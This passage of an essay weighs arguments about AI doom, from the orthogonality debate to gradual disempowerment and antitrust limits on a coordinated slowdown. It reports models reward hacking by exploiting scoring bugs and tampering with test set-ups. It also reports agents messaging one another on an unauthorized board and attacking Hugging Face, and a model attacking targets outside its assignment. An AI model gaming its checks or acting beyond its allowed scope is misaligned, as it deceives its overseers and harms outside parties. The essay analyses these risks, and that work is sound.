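Chiang remarks in one sentence that a superintelligent AI "ought to realize" the folly of covering the planet in strawberries. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn a similar thought into a formal objection. They reduce the argument for AI doom to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is orthogonality, which they state as the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

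Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control. Orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching a goal that somebody has already set. Because the meaning changes, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

They then try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can examine their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful, because a chess program can beat any human without any information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have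 to work out that its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology affect its chances of winning.

Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved successor to the Go program AlphaGo. According to the argument for AI doom, this program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but apparently cannot think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They can find no principled reason why a program capable of the first thought would be incapable of the second.

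The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that there is no such line. He accepts that the machine can consider every thought on their list. But to decide whether one goal is better than another, it needs a measure of "better", and until it changes its goal, that measure is the goal it already has. A paperclip machine that considers preserving ecosystems instead will judge that option by how many paperclips it leads to, so it will nearly always keep its current goal.

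He does allow for exceptions. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip machine adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The paperclip machine would then change its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* had made the point more briefly in 2018, in words that could almost be an answer to Chiang. It denies that a highly intelligent system must realize that making paperclips is "dumb" and turn to something worthwhile, such as art or human happiness. It cites the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason serves our passions and cannot produce them. On this view, a machine could fully understand that people hate its goal without that knowledge giving it a reason to stop.

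When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than office supplies, Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for that reason would never have been a paperclip maximizer. His reply works well for a machine with one clear, rigid final goal, but he partly makes it true by definition, and it leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine. Häggström says it is debatable whether people have final goals at all, and that how often a superintelligent machine would reconsider its own may depend on its design. He also takes seriously the possibility that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody wants, in which case the machine would have moral facts to discover.

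Even then, the discovery might not motivate it to act differently. Müller and Cannon note that Kant expected greater rationality to bring both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, whereas Hume denied this. They think defenders of the argument for AI doom could side with Hume but would have to argue for that position. Southan, Ward and Semler challenge Häggström's reply in a different way in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a paperclip machine could give up paperclips without being instrumentally irrational. But rationality would only permit this change, and the new goal could as easily be worse as better.

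Müller and Cannon are less reassuring than Chiang. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage, and might even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They also allow that they may be wrong, and think the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### Knowing what people want

In 2021 philosophers had to settle such questions by imagining machines, but they can now ask a language model. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He took the example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose imaginary machine gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. GPT-4o listed sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would consider giving people tumours, it said no, because the point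 was to save lives and end suffering.

Thorstad concludes that current language models are much less likely than simple programs to cause a disaster by following a badly worded goal. A program that deals only with keys and chests may start collecting keys for their own sake, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. This is a good answer to stories in which a machine follows its instructions absurdly literally. It is also the best evidence for Chiang's view that a clever machine would stop and think, since GPT-4o did consider whether the plan was a good idea. But Thorstad was only talking to the model, which had not been given the task of curing cancer.

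Models have behaved less well when given work to do. METR, an American research organization that measures what AI systems can do, gave models from several developers tasks in software development and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that some of them tried to get impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the set-up, instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Vague instructions do not explain it, because METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make sure that the wording was clear and cheating was hard. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and acknowledged that users did not want them.

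Chiang's test of human-level thought was whether a machine could recognize a pattern in its own behaviour. It is awkward for him that the models METR tested could at least describe their behaviour and say what was wrong with it, but still cheated. They seem to have been in a similar position to a tax lawyer exploiting a loophole, who usually knows what parliament intended.

Chiang, who regards a chatbot as a fictional character, could answer that the models' disavowals showed no more insight than a murderer's confession in a novel. He might be right, but that would not comfort readers who fear AI, because skilled machines that do not stop to think are what the doomsday stories describe. If the models did have insight, it did not keep them from cheating. Chiang could still hope that a much more intelligent system would pay more attention to its own misgivings. METR's tests do not rule that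 out, and cheating for a higher score falls far short of trying to disempower humanity.

A model's explanation of its own behaviour may also be a guess, based on what people have written about AI. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for something closer to real self-knowledge by planting a concept in a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model couldn't work out the answer by rereading the text. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. The experiment suggests that models have some unreliable ability to monitor themselves, but noticing a planted idea is much simpler than asking whether a goal is good.

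### Who would let a machine do that?

Chiang mentions the objection that people would never give an AI so much autonomy, and the forecasters' reply that an off switch would be useless. He does not ask whether people would be that careful, and there is now some evidence that they are not.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill. In an independent investigation published the following month, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

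The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not establish until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then moved to contain them. The forecasters Chiang had in mind expected a superintelligence to use cunning to get around its off switch. These agents were not superintelligent. For about a week OpenAI did not know that it had anything to switch off, so they had no off switch to get around.

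People gave the agents that attacked Hugging Face enough freedom to be useful and believed that the barriers around them would hold. Nobody decided to allow the attack. Anthropic made a similar mistake. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company's models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, the first in April. Such accidents are a strong reason to doubt that people will keep AI systems under close control, particularly when an agent that has to ask permission for every step is slower and less profitable.

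The Hugging Face attack is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument for AI doom. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so it is not surprising that they hacked. If METR is right about their motive, they wanted information to help with the task, which fits instrumental convergence on a small scale, but they were not seeking lasting power over anyone. The number of attackers is less alarming than it sounds, because 700 agents that run on the same or similar models and read one another's messages do not make their decisions independently. The damage was also nowhere near the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

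A later test gives little reason to expect that more capable models will behave better of their own accord. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a version of GPT-6 Astra without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, was 6.3 per cent. The comparison covers only two models, and the targets were simulated, so it does not establish a trend.

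### Faster horses

Doctorow's best-known argument about the technology is older than ChatGPT. In *Full Employment* (2020), he wrote that he could see no path from steady improvements in machine learning to a general AI, any more than from improvements in horse-breeding to "an internal combustion engine". In later versions he changed the engine to a locomotive. He gave his reason a few months after the first version, in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results* (2020), where he called machine learning "a statistical inference tool" that finds correlations in the data it learns from. For example, if you always type "darling" after "hey", your phone will learn to suggest it.

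That description fits a phone's keyboard, and language models also begin by learning to predict the next piece of text. But how a system learns does not settle what it will be able to do. A program that has to predict the next line of a mathematical proof will do better if it can follow the proof. The comparison with horses holds only if prediction and intelligence are as different as muscle and combustion, which is the point in dispute. It also implies that better statistics will only ever produce better keyboards.

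Several measures now allow a rough check on that forecast. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest tier is meant to challenge professional mathematicians. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI has reported its results. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. Anthropic also publishes figures on its own use of its model Claude.

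| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | QbitAI |
| Length of task completed half the time | 3.5 minutes, for a model released in March 2023 | At least 16 hours, for a model tested in March 2026 | METR |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | ARC Prize Foundation |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic |

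Epoch corrected many faulty FrontierMath problems between the two results, so the percentages come from different versions of the test. METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. The ARC-AGI-3 result depends on the software around the model, and rises to 99.9 per cent with features that OpenAI designed. Anthropic's figure is self-reported and counts lines of code, which are a poor measure of useful work. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan in September 2026.

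Even so, the models' mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the comparison to a better keyboard. FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, so a model can't recall a printed solution. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it was not yet selling. Many include proofs that a computer can check, though the company warned that the results without them could contain errors.

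Some well-informed people still think the current approach will fall short. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Excellent test results do not refute either of them, because a system could solve very hard problems and still lack something that human-level intelligence requires.

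The argument for AI doom may require less than that. Carlsmith's first premise requires only systems that outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, whether or not a philosopher would call them intelligent. A horse that could pull a goods train would not be a locomotive, but a railway company would still have to compete with it. Persuasion is one task that confers power. In a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

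Doctorow's horse-breeding comparison also applies only to language models. The railway came from people who were working on something other than horses, and if language models stop improving, the companies can spend their money on other methods, including LeCun's.

### Computers that improve themselves

Chiang makes his most careful argument about machines in *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), where he disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion. He compares I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine with St Anselm's attempt to prove that God exists by defining him as the greatest being we can imagine. He points out that people with an IQ of 160 can't raise anyone else's from 70 to 100, and that someone with an IQ of 300 might be able to raise other people's only to 200, which would end the process. His best example is the compiler, a program that translates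 a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. A good compiler can translate its own code and so become faster, but repeating this only produces another copy. He also doesn't think speed alone would help. An AI with the ability of an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year, might write something the size of Windows XP, but creating a smarter AI would take a research breakthrough. Breakthroughs come from many people who build on one another's work, so he suspects that replacing them might take something like eight billion human-level AIs. He concludes that nobody has given a good reason to believe in an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible.

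The estimate of eight billion is the weakest part of the essay. Chiang reasons that only one person in several thousand can earn a doctorate in physics, so a company might have to create several thousand human-level AIs to get one that could. But it could then copy that one. A research group of copies might lack variety, which supports his point about needing many minds, but the company would not need to create as many AIs as there are people on Earth to staff the group.

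AI systems have also begun to do some of the work that Chiang expected people to go on doing. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Its own models made the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In an independent test in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

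None of these figures shows whether the improvements will build on one another, as an intelligence explosion would require. Suppose the first generation of AI researchers makes the next 10 per cent better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The total improvement would then level off at about 21 per cent, the kind of plateau Chiang describes. If every generation instead made the next 10 per cent better, AI researchers would be more than twice as good after eight improvements. Anthropic's 26 per cent measures the share of the work that Claude leads, which could rise to 100 per cent in either case.

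## Corporate harm and AI risk as rival or shared causes

People who accept that future machines could be dangerous still have to decide how much effort to put into that risk while companies are doing harm with the AI they already have. Doctorow accuses AI companies of hype, and he also calls worry about dangerous future machines a distraction. That worry could distract people even if everyone involved were sincere.

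### Does talk of doom crowd out present harm?

In the headline of a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The two concerns are logically compatible, but journalists, officials and donors have limited time and money, so one could still displace the other. Researchers can test whether it does.

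Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

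Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The first and third studies used only Americans, and half the people in the second were British. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. A p-value below 0.05, the usual standard for statistical significance, means that chance would rarely produce so large a difference. With 69 tests, three or four would probably meet that standard by luck alone, so the researchers adjusted their p-values to compensate. The table shows how reading about extinction changed people's ratings of AI's present harms.

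| Rating of present harms | Study | Participants | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 3,000 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 4,800 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 3,000 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 4,800 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their seriousness | 2 | 3,000 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
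| Their seriousness | 3 | 4,800 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But the only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms is that participants in the second study rated those harms as less serious. That drop narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not replicate it. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

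Some readers overstated this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously, in a University of Zurich news release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants read five headlines once, and months of alarming news might affect them differently. They could also rate both bias and extinction a nine, whereas a legislative committee with time for only one subject has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

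The evidence about institutions is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the Distraction Argument into four supposed effects of doom talk: it attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies shift discussion to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that don't exist yet. The paper finds little support for any of these. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and probably also caused much of the talk of doom. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is roughly the opposite of what the argument predicts.

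One of the seven philosophers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and a critic could choose different examples. Three of the four round tables on risk at the 2023 Bletchley summit covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one covered AI's effects on society. The philosophers answer that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as environmental summits discuss the climate more than the loss of local habitats. They also concede some real trade-offs. For example, removing bias from a model's training data helps people now but may do nothing to prevent extinction.

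Money is another possible source of rivalry. Garrison Lovely, an American journalist, interviewed people on both sides for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies discriminatory AI, told Lovely that one side "has just way more money and power than the other side". Lovely cites an estimate that AI safety start-ups and non-profits received $144 million in 2022, four times as much as in 2020, but he could not find a comparable figure for work on present harms.

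But the greater funding for work on extinction risk has not necessarily come at the expense of work on corporate harm. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after extinction risk became front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Both causes also have very little money compared with the industry. According to Lovely, companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, mostly to make it more capable and profitable.

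Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilization. They find that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, even campaigners who care only about preventing extinction have reason to talk about present harm.

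### Doctorow's wager

In April 2026 Doctorow shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who insisted several times that it would be wildly irresponsible not to take measures against the possibility of dangerous superhuman AI. A few days later, on Pluralistic, Doctorow compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that a rational person should live as though God exists. He reasoned that a believer gives up a few pleasures if wrong but gains eternal happiness if right, and that because the prize is infinite, any chance above zero justifies the bet.

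Doctorow's own objection is to ask "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, people had already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a god out of software, without success. Sam Altman wanted another $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Elon Musk proposed surrounding the sun with solar collectors made from dismantled planets, and Doctorow wrote that if that also failed, a believer could always ask for a second sun.

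This is a good question for anyone investing in AI, but the trillions were spent on building the technology, and Bengio was arguing for precautions against it. He had told Lovely that building AI systems "that could overpower us and have their own self-interest by design" should be a crime. A government that took this advice would prevent some of the spending Doctorow complains about. But Bengio's organization, LawZero, also hopes to create an international consortium that will produce safe and open AI as a public good. That would cost money, and its donors could fairly ask when to give up.

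Bengio's argument also works with finite stakes. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of whatever we value and has a 5 per cent chance of happening. The expected loss is 5 units. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would reduce that loss by 0.5 units, so it would be worth taking if it meant giving up less than 0.5 units. The table shows how the value of the same precaution changes with the probability of catastrophe.

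| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss, in units | Value of removing a tenth of the risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One in a billion | 0.0000001 | 0.00000001 |

A precaution that meant giving up 0.3 units would be well worth taking at a probability of 5 per cent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but not at 1 per cent. At one in a billion, hardly any precaution would be worth discussing. Doctorow and Bengio therefore disagree mainly about the probability. Doctorow begins his post by saying that he doesn't think current techniques will lead to intelligence. If he is right, Bengio's precautions are probably not worth taking, but the comparison with Pascal gives no further reason to think so.

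The comparison better fits the longtermist argument that Gebru recalled hearing. If counting future people raised the loss from 100 units to 100 billion, removing a tenth of a one-in-a-billion risk would reduce the expected loss by 10 units. By Doctorow's account, Bengio thinks the danger is likely enough to matter without counting future people.

Doctorow's question also applies to people who take precautions. A homeowner who insures a house that never burns down has not lost a bet. But she should pay less for insurance if an electrician finds that the wiring is safe, and a person who fears AI should likewise be able to say what evidence would lower their estimate of the risk. Anyone who can't is in much the same position Doctorow describes.

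Doctorow and Bengio both want "international digital public goods", software that anyone can inspect and no single company controls. Doctorow wants them immediately, because other countries depend on American products that Donald Trump could order companies to switch off, from John Deere's tractors to the office software that Denmark runs on. He ended the post by proposing that they fight corporations first, since he saw these as the artificial lifeforms already out of control. He suggested that defeating them might leave the people trying to summon an "evil god" without the means to do it, and offered to help fight the god if it was still a threat afterwards.

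The offer is worth taking seriously, since public software and people who know how to audit it would be useful for both purposes. But its value depends on how soon superhuman AI arrives. The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect ten years later. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2060 could agree to Doctorow's plan of fighting corporations first with little risk. Bengio thinks it might arrive within a few years, so help that came after a long fight against corporations could be too late. Free tractor software would also do little by itself to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

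### One cause for both dangers

Lovely addressed his essay to socialists, who he thought had been conspicuously quiet about extinction. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary for his newsletter Obsolete, he writes that left-wing friends tell him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He finds this "not exactly reassuring", since companies that already impose risks on everyone else in pursuit of profit are likely to do the same with a more dangerous product. In a section of the essay called "Capitalism Makes It Worse", the policy researcher Markus Anderljung warns that anyone who worries about capitalism today should worry more about an economy run largely by AI systems trained to maximize profit.

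His main example is OpenAI's brief dismissal of Sam Altman. OpenAI's board had a legal duty to humanity instead of to investors, so that the pursuit of profit would not corrupt the company. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and the entire staff. Most employees threatened to accept, and the board took him back. Later reporting suggested that the board had acted because it distrusted Altman, not because of an immediate danger from AI. The episode is therefore good evidence that a board will struggle to restrain a company against the wishes of its main investor and staff, though it does little to show that OpenAI was ignoring a particular risk.

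Lovely discloses in the essay that he had volunteered in effective altruism and received a grant from one of its funds, but his account of the incentives doesn't depend on those sympathies. A better objection is that governments take reckless risks too. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but a leak from its secret biological weapons programme killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and its reactor at Chernobyl exploded seven years later. Lovely can accept this, since he claims that capitalism worsens the danger, not that it is the only source. But it is a problem for anyone who thinks, as Doctorow's offer suggests, that defeating the corporations might be enough.

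*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) connects the two dangers more closely. It describes how people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. People influence companies and governments deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have even more influence through their work, which is easy to overlook because companies and governments have always needed it.

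A shop sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they earn wages. In the United States, consumers account for roughly 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers. Companies would earn more by serving whoever still had money, including other companies and perhaps AI systems acting on their own behalf. People might become richer for a while as the economy grew, but data centres could later outcompete them for land and energy.

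Governments also depend on people for taxes, educated labor and military service, and this dependence has encouraged rulers to build schools and extend rights. Rulers who live on oil money need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which an automated army might not do. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government with AI officials and AI police could keep holding elections while paying little attention to voters.

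An invented example shows how workers could lose influence without becoming poorer. A country produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers, and taxes all income at 30 per cent. Workers provide 18 of the 30 units the government collects. AI then raises production to 600 units while wages stay at 60. Workers earn and pay the same as before, but the government now collects 180 units, so a strike that once threatened more than half of its revenue would threaten only a tenth.

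Taxing the owners of AI and sharing out the proceeds, the obvious remedy, would leave citizens living on payments from a government that no longer needed them, which would give it power over them. Companies enriched by AI could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax. This is a serious problem for Chiang's Danish thought experiment, since Denmark's government may look after Danes partly because it relies on their work.

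Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that human officials and soldiers still carry out what voters decide. We have no example of a democracy in which nearly everyone is economically unnecessary, so we can only guess how well voting alone would protect people.

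*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is weak because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and paying customers. A society that was falling apart might stop improving AI before it could do without people.

Gradual disempowerment is a different route to the outcome Carlsmith fears. His fourth premise requires machines that seek power in ways nobody intended. In gradual disempowerment, every machine might do as its owner asks, so solving the technical problem of obedience would not prevent it. Chiang made a similar point about giving an obedient machine to ExxonMobil, though he had in mind a company misusing its power, not people losing their usefulness to all companies at once. Critics of capitalism can take this scenario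 seriously without believing in machines with wills of their own, but they have to accept that AI will become good enough to replace most workers, which Doctorow denies.

The reviewer who disputed Doctorow's line about a marketing ploy still wants the case for AI safety to include his reverse centaurs, people who spend their days assisting a machine. These workers may lose the skill they need to notice the machine's mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, found a possible example among Polish doctors who looked for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 22 per cent of examinations done without it, down from 28 per cent before. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

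If the effect is real, Doctorow's complaint about work is also a reason to fear losing control of AI. Many plans for keeping AI safe rely on a person who checks the machine's work. A company that cuts its staff to a few hurried reviewers makes that check less reliable, even if its managers only wanted to save on wages. A union contract that gave reviewers enough time and kept their skills in use would help with both problems.

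### Promises that a company can take back

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

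Like Anthropic's later refusal to slow down alone, the change is better evidence about competition than about the company's sincerity, since even a company with a reputation for caution made its willingness to stop depend on what its rivals were doing. Kulveit and colleagues predict this kind of pressure, in which firms that keep close human oversight lose ground to those that don't. Competition doesn't rule out every pause. OpenAI interrupted some of its training later that year, but it did so after its agents had misbehaved, not because a policy written in advance required it.

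Outside control was also weak. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provided for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor may still uncover something that embarrasses a company into acting. But if a rival's progress makes the commitments a disadvantage, the companies can abandon them, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge.

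The accord supports Chiang's 2017 complaint that governments had hardly tried to restrain technology companies. It also strengthens Carlsmith's premise about incentives, because a company that expects no penalty has less reason to hold back a system it is tempted to release. A critic of corporate power and someone who fears extinction from AI would both have wanted a stricter accord.

### Breaking companies up or asking them to cooperate

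The two groups might not agree on what that should be. Doctorow has long campaigned against technology monopolies, and the usual remedies are to break up dominant companies and make it easier for new ones to compete. Amodei's coordinated slowdown would require the leading developers to cooperate. Antitrust policy tries to create more rivals and keep them from making deals, but an agreement to slow down is easier to reach and police when there are few companies and they talk to one another.

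More developers could mean more chances of an accident. If each of three companies had an independent 2 per cent chance of releasing a disastrous system in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 6 per cent. With ten companies it would be about 18 per cent. But ten smaller companies might not be able to afford such powerful systems. If the chance for each fell to 0.5 per cent, the total would be about 5 per cent, slightly lower than with three large ones. Breaking up the industry could therefore make it safer or more dangerous, depending on how much of the danger comes from concentrated money and how much from the number of companies competing.

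American law already makes it difficult for AI companies to agree privately to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to deals that limit output. Safety is a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1978 and refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful.

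Yomoyomo's suspicion of a cartel is reasonable even if every executive involved is frightened. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting it. Companies that can agree to delay a dangerous product can also agree to delay a useful one, or to keep prices high while they wait, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which they are doing.

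Governments can make exceptions to antitrust law. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president approve some agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 officials used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A similar agreement on AI could let developers share information about dangerous behaviour or delay a particular kind of training, with officials present to stop them from discussing prices.

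A law that set the same limits for every developer would remove most of the conflict, because the companies would not have to reach an agreement among themselves. In the strawberry valley, a charge on each acre reduced the harm from both competing growers and a monopolist. Doctorow's many small companies could then coexist with Bengio's precautions. But the law would not bind developers in other countries, so governments would face the companies' problem of having to decide whether to slow down before knowing what their rivals would do.
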